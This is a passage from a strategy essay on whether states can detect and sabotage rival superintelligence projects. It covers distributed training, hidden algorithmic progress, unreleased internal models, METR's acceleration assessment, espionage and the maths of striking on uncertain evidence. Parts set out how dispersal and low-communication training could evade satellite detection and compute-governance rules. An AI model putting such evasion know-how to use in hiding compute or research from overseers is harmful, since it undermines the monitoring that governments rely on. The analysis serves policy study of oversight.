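*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce data exchange by a factor of as much as 500. That would shorten the DeepSeek example from 5,000 years to about ten, which is still far too long, so newer methods also compress each exchange. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), sites trained alone for 30 steps at a time and compressed each exchange 146-fold. Together, these two changes cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

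The copies of the model drift apart between merges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI interprets earlier experiments as showing that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single cluster. More recent results are better for small numbers of sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a newer version of the method, reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for models trained this way and 64.4% for conventionally trained ones. The largest model in that team's scaling tests had only 9 billion parameters, so the comparison may not hold for frontier models.

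### The largest runs so far

Developers with their own data centres have gone furthest. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among models trained across several sites, though the distances are not public. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

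Runs over the public internet are smaller. The largest model trained this way in 2025 was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. But when Lidin and colleagues tested a version of it on MMLU, a four-choice exam, it scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Two larger runs followed in 2026. The table compares them with INTELLECT-1, the best-known early example. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads.

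| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Time or speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers of eight H100 chips | 18% of the time went on merging |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 servers of eight B200 chips | 5.5% of the time went on merging |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100 chips in five American data centres | Training about 35% slower than with the chips together; a further 18% of the time went on merging |

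Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but is a much smaller achievement. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the training run as a demonstration that the system works. His company stopped it after about two days to save money, when the model had trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. With both losses combined, the run probably went at little more than half the speed the same chips would have reached in one place.

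Covenant-72B is a finished model that performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. The 5.5% in the table understates its inefficiency because it covers only waiting time and omits any learning lost to drift.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. But Epoch AI thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale already, and that the harder problem is gathering enough chips, because these projects depend on small companies and volunteers. A government that already owns the chips does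 not have that problem, so the small size of the public runs is weak evidence about what a state could do.

### A few large sites or many small ones

Kryś and colleagues call a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it and "decentralised" if a community pools its computers with nobody in charge. A secret state project would be distributed, however small its sites. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system, and such a run would be an odd target for MAIM because there might be no single government to threaten. For a rival trying to watch a state's project, the size of each site matters more than who owns it.

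Developers have a commercial reason to link large sites, since no single place can easily supply enough electricity. Epoch AI worked out how an American company could run a 10-gigawatt training project across 23 sites, each beside an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The sites would exchange gradients at every training step over 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. For a model of 72 trillion parameters, each link would need 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and exchanging data would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

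Satellites could find all 23 sites, since even the smallest would draw 30 times the roughly 10 MW above which they can reliably find conventional data centres. A rival might still fail to realise that the sites were working on one model. It would also be unwise to treat the dispersal itself as a sign of bad intentions, because there is a commercial motive for it. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link many sites only when they need around 10 GW or more.

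Pluralis, a company that develops methods for training one model across many small sites, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world. No satellite could have picked out the chips' locations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a determined developer could use distributed training to evade rules that rely on detecting large clusters, unless governments add other ways of finding the chips.

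Splitting a project among twenty small sites would waste nearly half its compute, by Epoch AI's rough rule. A government that feared sabotage might accept that loss, though a company competing on price would not.

### How dispersal weakens sabotage

Spreading training across many sites makes them harder to find, and destroying some of them stops less of the work. The second effect depends on how tightly the developer has linked the sites. If they exchange gradients at every step, as in Epoch AI's 23-site design, a saboteur might need to disable only one site or cable to hold up all the other sites until engineers found a workaround.

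Low-communication training removes much of that weakness. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into units that train at their own pace. A central coordinator merges the updates from whichever units have reported. When the researchers deliberately removed whole units, training continued, and the units later rejoined. The researchers also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure about every 26 seconds. With eight units, 88% of the system's capacity still did useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop faulty chips.

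The team was planning for breakdowns, which strike at random and which engineers repair. An attacker would choose its targets and try to destroy them for good. The coordinator is an obvious one, although it runs on ordinary processors, and every unit holds a copy of the model, so a developer could presumably rebuild it. Still, the basic protection should carry over from accidents to attacks. If a run has N equal sites and an attacker destroys k of them, the remaining work takes roughly

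N / (N − k)

times as long.

In the earlier example of twenty sites, each with a 10% chance of discovery, a rival had an 88% chance of finding at least one but would find only two on average. Destroying two would extend the remaining training time from 100 days to 111. The rival would have to destroy ten sites to double the remaining time, and its chance of finding that many is less than one in 100,000. If all the chips had been at one site with the same 10% chance of discovery, the rival would have had a 10% chance of stopping the whole run.

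The earlier condition for deterrence depends on q, the chance of detection, and s, the chance that sabotage then works. Dispersal can reduce s to almost nothing while q stays high. Even if the developer would lose as much from sabotage as it would gain from success, qs must exceed 0.5 to deter it, so with q at 0.88, s must exceed 0.57. A rival that expects to find only two of twenty sites could not reach that level.

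These figures again treat each discovery as independent, which favours the developer. Rahman notes that inspecting a single site may produce evidence that exposes the rest, but he also recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits, because the training run can survive the loss of some sites. This problem is harder for a saboteur. Attacking the first site it finds would warn the developer to move or protect the others, while waiting to find most of them would give the project time to finish. Attacking a dozen sites in different cities at once would also look much more like the start of a war than disabling one data centre would.

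Covert tampering may be a better option than missile strikes against a dispersed project, because each site is another way in and the developer merges every site's work into the shared model. Lidin and colleagues had to guard against tampering because anyone could join their run. Their system tested whether each participant's update improved the model on small samples of text, and scaled updates so that no unusually large one could dominate the average. A state running its own sites could check updates in the same way, although the checks might miss subtle damage.

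### What dispersal does not hide

Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Losses from drift mean that a project divided among many sites needs more chips than one at a single site. Chip tracking would therefore still work. A register that follows chips from the factory does not depend on the size of the building where they end up, and twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would leave as many chips unaccounted for as one cluster of 100,000. Rahman rates a register that also verifies chips' locations as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states.

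Dispersing a project also increases the risk of leaks by staff. Each site needs people to install and repair the machines, so a dispersed project employs more people than a single cluster with the same chips, and any of them might talk. If each employee independently had a 0.1% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, with 200 employees, and about 86% with 2,000. The real increase would be smaller because technicians who know only that they look after some servers would have less to reveal.

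Rahman thinks whistleblower programmes would work very well against private developers but poorly against states. The larger workforce could still give a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit, and a spy who handled purchasing or schedules for the whole project would be far more useful than one who worked at a single site.

Splitting a training run across many sites does not reduce its total power consumption, but it makes that consumption a much less useful clue. Twenty sites of 6 MW draw 120 MW between them, which would stand out at a single site but go unnoticed in a large country's statistics. An observer would already have to suspect the sites to add up their consumption.

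Network links would reveal a hidden project only if it connected large sites, because that would take thousands of kilometres of new fibre along major roads, with permits and construction crews. Low-communication runs need far less bandwidth. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says existing connections between data centres can more or less provide. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the volume and destinations of a cluster's traffic might reveal a divided run, but only if cloud companies shared their records. Rahman doubts that traffic monitoring would work against anyone.

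### Research by many agents at once

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is the hardest part of AI development to disperse. Later stages are easier, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer uses the scored attempts to improve it. The attempts can take place almost anywhere because the copies of the model making them can be a few updates out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 800 computers generated attempts, and generating them took four times as much compute as the training itself, according to Epoch AI.

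AI agents doing research would need even less coordination. Each agent is a running copy of a finished model and needs only enough chips to run that copy. Agents can share their results as text and code. An agent that wrote a million words a day would produce about 6 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the data one site exchanges in a single uncompressed training step for DeepSeek-V3. If a rival destroyed one site, agents elsewhere could keep working, and the project would lose only the work at that site that hadn't been backed up.

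This is awkward for MAIM, whose main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion carried out by such agents. The recursion would be slightly harder to disperse than the agents, though, because AI research also involves experiments, some of which are training runs that need many chips close together, and the project would eventually have to train a successor model. A rival might therefore have a better chance of seeing the experiments and the final training run than the agents at work, but by then it might have little time left to respond.

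Existing controls on running models don't offer much help either. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that current rules apply to the compute used in training, while capability increasingly comes from how developers run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools and memory. He assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. Fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them, but he judged none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

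Running agents at many sites creates a new risk for the developer, because every site needs a copy of the model unless the developer divides it between sites and accepts slower work. A spy who reached the least protected site could steal the whole model, and a rival might prefer that to destroying the chips.

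## Progress that cannot be seen from outside an AI laboratory

A rival that found every site and counted every chip would still not know how capable the models running there were. Developers keep getting more from the same hardware, and they use their best models internally before releasing anything comparable. The evidence of both is on the developer's computers and in what its staff know. To obtain it, MAIM relies mainly on espionage, which good security can block.

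### What a chip count leaves out

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers cites R1 as a reason not to judge a rival by its hardware. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on R1 than American companies were spending on frontier models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. The release shook financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. If American officials could miss progress at a company that published its models for anyone to download, they can hardly count on noticing it in a secret project.

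Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute, and estimates of its speed differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate by Ho and colleagues that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, and estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, based on a line drawn through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It includes gains from the later stages of training. This estimate is probably too high. In the online discussion of MIRI's paper, one commenter accepted that the cost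 of reaching a benchmark score fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the progress in algorithms.

Outsiders have also misjudged how much compute the leading models need. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capability.

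One of those public estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who works from chip specifications and prices. He had guessed that training one of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but halved the guess after Kaplan's disclosure, in a thread on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). An intelligence service that overestimated a rival's compute in the same way would search for larger sites than the rival needed and dismiss some that were large enough.

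### A frontier training run on 10,000 chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then complete

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

so 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

Such a site draws roughly 10 MW, about the limit of reliable satellite detection. In less than a year, a project that satellites could barely detect could do as much computing as went into most of the Claude models of 2026. To match those models, it would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, which it would have to invent, steal or wait for others to publish.

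The same capability gets easier to hide each year. The table shows how the 290-day run would change after one year at each of the rates above.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Days needed on 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 96 | 3,300 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 48 | 1,700 |
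| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 18 | 630 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 5 | 170 |

At the sixfold rate, the site would need under 2 MW and could use the same cooling equipment as a hotel. The highest rate can't continue for long, because after two years it would leave only three chips, too few to hold a frontier model in memory.

Lawmakers face a similar problem. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. A regulator can enforce the lower threshold by requiring companies to report their training runs, but a foreign intelligence service can't require such reports. A run of that size would take 1,000 H100-equivalents 290 days and draw only about 1 MW.

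### Why a dangerous project may still need many chips

A leading developer uses only part of its compute for any single training run. It also runs many experiments to decide how to train a model, and some of these fail. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning on the finished models, according to backslashN, but presumably not the research that came before. If the final run uses a tenth of a project's total compute, the whole project needs 10²⁷ operations, which would take 10,000 H100-equivalents about eight years. Finishing in 290 days would take 100,000 H100-equivalents, the figure used earlier for a project of strategic size.

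Research agents also need chips, and a recursion might involve a very large number of agents. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Nesov guesses that some Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, which gives 9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An agent that writes a million words a day, or about 1.3 million tokens, and reads ten times as much would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. One H100 chip at 40% use supplies 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, enough for two or three such agents.

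A 10,000-chip site could therefore run about 26,000 such agents if it did nothing else. A million agents would need about 380,000 chips and several hundred megawatts. These estimates are rough, and models that use less compute would need fewer chips. But the estimates suggest that a state could hide a recursion with tens of thousands of agents much more easily than one with a million, and that even the smaller one would be short of chips for experiments.

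The MIRI estimate concerns the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached, when other developers may know roughly how to get there, but the project that matters most for MAIM is one that pulls ahead of everyone. Nesov points out that Kaplan's disclosure covered only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of similar quality would still need 10²⁶.

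This helps a state watching for a breakout, but perhaps not for long, because last year's frontier model may be good enough to automate much of this year's research. Others in the same thread worried about Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. One commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than assumed in the plan and that any pause would have to be shorter.

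A foreign government can still use a count of a rival's chips to put an upper limit on what the rival could be doing. But better algorithms let the rival do more with the same chips, and the government may not find out that the algorithms have improved.

### Models that only insiders use

Outsiders can test released models, but these may lag behind what the developer has internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's article, identified three unreleased models in his charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier that also included an unreleased model from November.

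Someone who sees only released models can misjudge the speed of progress as well as its level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a person who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, one of MAIM's critics, who says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users have. If that is roughly right, a rival that subscribed to a released model would learn little about what thousands of copies could do together inside the company.

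The delay matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a rival judges progress by public releases, which come three months after employees start using a model. If research doubles in speed, the rival's estimate misses what used to be six months of progress. A developer that feared sabotage could also stop releasing its best models, which would make its progress appear to slow even as it accelerated.

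### METR's view from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest any outsider has come to measuring such an acceleration. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the assessment worked. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, but it learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place models unknown to the public on the same timeline as released ones.

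Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Progress that once took a year would take about nine months at the lower rate and four months at the higher one.

Benchmark scores alone couldn't show how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's composite capability score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR thought AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

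Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that the company withheld from the public a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Any developer would reasonably have the same worry about showing a rival state how its research was going, because facts that prove how fast a laboratory is moving may also help others move faster.

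The redactions explain why the public knows so little, but METR had seen the redacted material and still could not establish the speed of research to within a factor of two. It reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to draw a red line at accelerating research. Anthropic's safety policy has such a line. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans that line. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from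 future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic may have been slow to notice its models crossing a lower threshold earlier in the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this almost four months after that date. Anthropic had every reason to look and METR had unusual access, yet they could not firmly date the crossing. A foreign government would need to do better from outside, and quickly enough to act.

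### Would anyone notice a recursion?

A full intelligence recursion would be a much bigger change than a doubling of speed, and might be easier to recognise. The dispute is mainly about whether it would last months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, or perhaps only days to weeks, as Abecassis argues. For sabotage to come in time,

T > L + C + A,

where T is the length of the recursion, L the delay before news of it reaches the rival, C the time analysts need to confirm the news, and A the time needed to approve and carry out an attack. If each of the three delays takes a month, the rival can stop a recursion of six months but not one of three weeks.

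Preparation can shorten the delays. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks routinely. A state with a spy in the right office and malicious code already in place might need only days. But it would have to maintain both for years without knowing when it would need them, and it would still struggle with the fastest cases Abecassis has in mind.

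Delaney leans towards a slower recursion. He expects the early stages, as AI takes over more of the research, to last long enough for China to see where the United States is heading. He also notes that very slow progress would remove much of the reason for an attack, because the leader might never gain a decisive advantage. MAIM therefore works best when a recursion is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to stop it.

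METR's findings give some support to both sides. According to Brinsa, staff at Anthropic described AI that mostly helped people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. That looks like a gradual start, which would give a rival some warning, but later progress could still be fast. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which is at the short end of what Hendrycks and Khoja expect but still far longer than a few weeks. A gradual start also makes it harder to tell when assisted research has become a recursion, which leaves room for the salami-slicing tactics that Delaney describes.

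A company that already runs large data centres could begin a recursion by moving chips from customers to research agents, which might leave nothing new to photograph. Customers might notice tighter usage limits or slower service, but these are common whenever demand is high. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee their AI agents. All three would reveal a lot about a recursion, but an outsider can't measure any of them without the developer's help or a spy.

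A government has to believe the activity matters as well as notice it. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics stayed in charge and turned out to be wrong, accurate reports about an American laboratory could reach Beijing without alarming anyone.

### What a spy could find out

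Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count on the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage" to give states the information they need. They have good reason to expect access, at least to American companies. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and Arnold agrees.

The material METR received for its assessment is a fair guide to what a spy should look for. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. A spy who copied these files would know far more than a satellite analyst, and might also see documents that the company would never show an evaluator.

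He would still have METR's problem of interpreting the data, with fewer chances to ask what the numbers meant. METR spent eleven weeks with the data and could talk to the people who produced it. Individual files can also mislead, even one that records pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and is one of the most closely guarded numbers in a laboratory. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they do research.

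Espionage could reveal that a project exists, who works on it, when employees started using a new model, and perhaps whether people still review the agents' work. The last of these bears directly on whether a recursion has begun. Espionage is less likely to reveal how many months remain before superintelligence, because the developer probably doesn't know either.

A spy inside a laboratory also poses a threat unrelated to deterrence. Arnold notes that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing secrets to overtake it. The developer can't tell which of the two an intruder intends, and the intruder's government may not have decided. A state that discovered a spy near its models would have to assume theft or preparation for sabotage, and would have strong reason to improve its security.

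### Protecting models while staying visible

Better security makes it harder to steal a model, but also harder for outsiders to see what it can do. For most purposes this tradeoff is worthwhile, because a stolen frontier model could help criminals, terrorists or a hostile government. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for developers to keep their models away from rogue actors. But MAIM also requires that rival states still be able to get into developers' systems.

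Delaney advises readers who prefer a MAIM standoff to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue security level 5. This is the top of RAND's five-level scale for protecting AI models and is meant to withstand even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Without it, he argues, rivals could see more of one another's projects and carry out more effective cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to turn to missiles. To readers who would rather see the United States race, he instead suggests hardening data centres early and investing in distributed training.

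Hendrycks and Khoja take a similar but vaguer position. They want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation, but they don't say how much protection is too much. Much of the security work that keeps out a foreign intelligence service also keeps out criminal gangs, and a company that had just lost a model to thieves would struggle to justify having kept its security weaker for the sake of strategic stability.

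As a compromise, developers could in principle aim for security that stops criminals and ordinary spying but not the best efforts of a major power. They would have to judge attackers' abilities accurately, and those abilities change. If AI makes skilled hacking easier, a gap that only a major power can use today may be open to many others in a year or two. The state watching the developer can't rely on the gap either, because the developer may close it at any time, perhaps without knowing that anyone was using it.

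Commercial pressure alone gives laboratories a reason to strengthen their security. Their algorithms are worth more now than when compute was the main advantage, because a competitor that stole them could get the same results with fewer chips. As algorithms improve faster, rivals have a greater need to see inside a laboratory, and the laboratory has more reason to keep everyone out.

### Unequal openness

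Arnold concludes that China can probably monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, most of them private companies with poor security, and the United States limits domestic surveillance. Chinese developers have close ties to their government and are legally required to assist it, and the government can watch its own citizens for signs of espionage with few restrictions.

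American companies also publish a good deal that China can learn without espionage. Kaplan's article appeared on 4 December 2026, and by the next day 机器之心 and IT之家 had given Chinese readers detailed accounts of the loss curves, the internal models and the training compute.

The United States has an advantage of its own because leading Chinese companies often release models for anyone to download. American researchers can examine these models directly and measure what they can do, which may teach them more about Chinese AI than China can learn about American AI by using an American model over the internet. But they can only examine what the companies choose to release, and a state project that had crossed a red line would be especially unlikely to publish its model.

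In the earlier condition for deterrence, q differs between the two countries. If China has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous American project in time and the United States has a 30% chance of detecting a Chinese one, the same threat of sabotage may restrain the United States but not China. These percentages are invented, but such an imbalance is plausible. It gives American leaders a reason to demand better security at home and to assume the worst about China, and both would weaken the standoff that MAIM is meant to preserve.

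### Hiding progress and exaggerating it

Besides keeping its progress secret, a state can deceive a rival into confidently misjudging it. Arnold expects a state under threat of sabotage to understate its progress, and gives the example of a Chinese disinformation campaign meant to convince the United States that China is further behind than it is. He considers this rational for China even though it would undermine MAIM. Delaney makes the related point that if the American government expected China to attack and expected to back down itself afterwards, its best course might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

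A state might also exaggerate its progress to convince a rival that sabotage would come too late, or that an attack would meet a devastating response from AI-enabled weapons. Companies have more ordinary reasons to exaggerate, such as attracting investors and staff. Exaggeration is dangerous under MAIM because a rival that believed the claim might attack a project that posed no threat.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long discuss whether governments should reveal secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability may impress or deter a rival, but it also gives the rival a chance to develop countermeasures. In their account, revealing makes more sense when the rival could do little in response, or when the government has other capabilities to fall back on.

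For AI, this suggests that a state's incentives would change as its project advanced. A rival that learned of an unfinished project could easily counter it by sabotaging the chips or the training run, so the state would have reason to hide it. Once the state had copied a superintelligence to many places, sabotage could achieve much less, and announcing the superintelligence could bring political advantages with little downside. A rival that waited for an announcement would probably hear it too late to act.

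Official denials would also tell a rival very little. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a dangerous secret project. The state then announces that its AI programme is modest and peaceful. A state with nothing to hide would say this 95% of the time, and one with a secret project 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a secret project is now

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19.

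The announcement moved the estimate by one percentage point. A statement is informative only if a state with a secret project would find it damaging or difficult to make.

Some disclosures do meet that standard. IT之家 reports that McCandlish admitted revealing Anthropic's training compute put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which is a reason to take the figures seriously. A listed company also risks lawsuits if it misleads its investors. A government laboratory working in secret has no investors to sue it, so it could publish false figures at little risk unless a spy or a defector contradicted them.

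## How uncertainty about a rival leads to mistaken strikes or missed projects

A government that cannot see inside a rival's laboratories, and has little reason to believe what the rival says about them, must still decide whether to attack. It may attack a harmless project or hold back while a dangerous one succeeds. Better intelligence makes both mistakes less likely. When intelligence is poor, reducing the risk of one mistake usually increases the risk of the other, so the government's choice depends on which it fears more.

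### When a strike looks worthwhile

Let p be the probability that a dangerous project exists, s the chance that a strike would stop it, L the loss to the observing state if the project succeeded, and C the cost of striking, including any retaliation. A state that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. A state that strikes pays C, and it still loses L if the project exists and survives, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − s)L. Striking is the better choice when

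psL > C, which means p > C / (sL).

With C = 10, s = 0.5 and L = 100, the threshold is 20%, so a government following this rule could attack a project it thought probably did not exist. If it expected to lose 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 2%.

Reducing the cost of an attack from 10 to 1 has the same effect. Covert sabotage at that cost would be worth trying at a probability of 2%, even with L at 100. States would therefore take the mildest steps on MAIM's escalation ladder with much weaker evidence than they would want before launching missiles. They would make more mistakes with these measures, but each mistake would do less damage.

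Concealment affects both sides of the inequality. A hidden project is harder to hit, which lowers s and raises the threshold. If a strike had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold in the first example would reach 100%, and the state would never attack. But if rivals can hide projects, a search that finds nothing cannot reduce p to zero. When the feared loss is large enough, even the small remaining probability may justify a strike.

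### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a state investigates 100 suspected projects, ten of which are dangerous. Poor monitoring detects half of the dangerous projects and raises false alarms over 10% of the harmless ones, producing five correct alarms and nine false ones. A project that triggers an alarm therefore has a 5/14, or about 36%, chance of being dangerous. Of the 86 projects that trigger no alarm, five, or 5.8%, are dangerous. Good monitoring, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would raise the first figure to about 91% and lower the second to about 1.1%.

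| Monitoring | p after an alarm | p after silence | Decision at a 20% threshold | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (50% detection, 10% false alarms) | 36% | 5.8% | Strike after an alarm | Strike in every case |
| Good (90% detection, 1% false alarms) | 91% | 1.1% | Strike after an alarm | Strike after an alarm |

At the 20% threshold, the poorly informed state strikes 14 projects, of which nine (64%) are harmless, and misses five dangerous ones. The well-informed state strikes about ten projects, of which about one is harmless, and misses one dangerous one. At the 2% threshold, the poorly informed state strikes all 100 projects because it can never be sure enough that a project is harmless.

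The example depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the projects are dangerous. If only 1% were, an alarm from the good system would be wrong slightly more than half the time, and one from the poor system would be wrong 95% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure for secret superintelligence projects, and analysts who disagreed about it could draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

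A state that wants to strike but has found no secret site would have to attack known data centres in the hope that one hosts the project, or attack something that every project depends on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. Such an attack could delay a hidden project even if nobody had found it, but it would also greatly harm ordinary users of AI, possibly including the attacker's own companies and allies.

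The risk of a mistaken strike also rises with the number of states watching. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome. The same could happen with sabotage. If three states watched a harmless project and each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The other two governments might prefer to leave the project alone, but they could not stop the third from attacking it.

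### Whether to wait for better evidence

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers explains why a government might act on an alarm without checking it again. Besides the false alarm over Chinese cloud computing, he describes the opposite error, in which American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. A state that feared this outcome, and thought a breakthrough could come suddenly, might decide that retaliation for a mistaken attack would be easier to bear than permanent domination. Arnold also raises the possibility that officials will have automated their sabotage plans, so that an alarm could lead to an attack before anyone reconsidered it.

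The value of checking a second source depends on how reliable that source is. After one alarm from the poor monitoring system, p is 36%. If the state then consults another source that is just as unreliable but makes its errors independently, a second alarm would raise p to 74%, and silence would lower it to 24%. Both figures are above the 20% threshold, so the state would strike whatever the second source reported. A good source would be worth waiting for, because its silence would lower p to about 5%, below the threshold.

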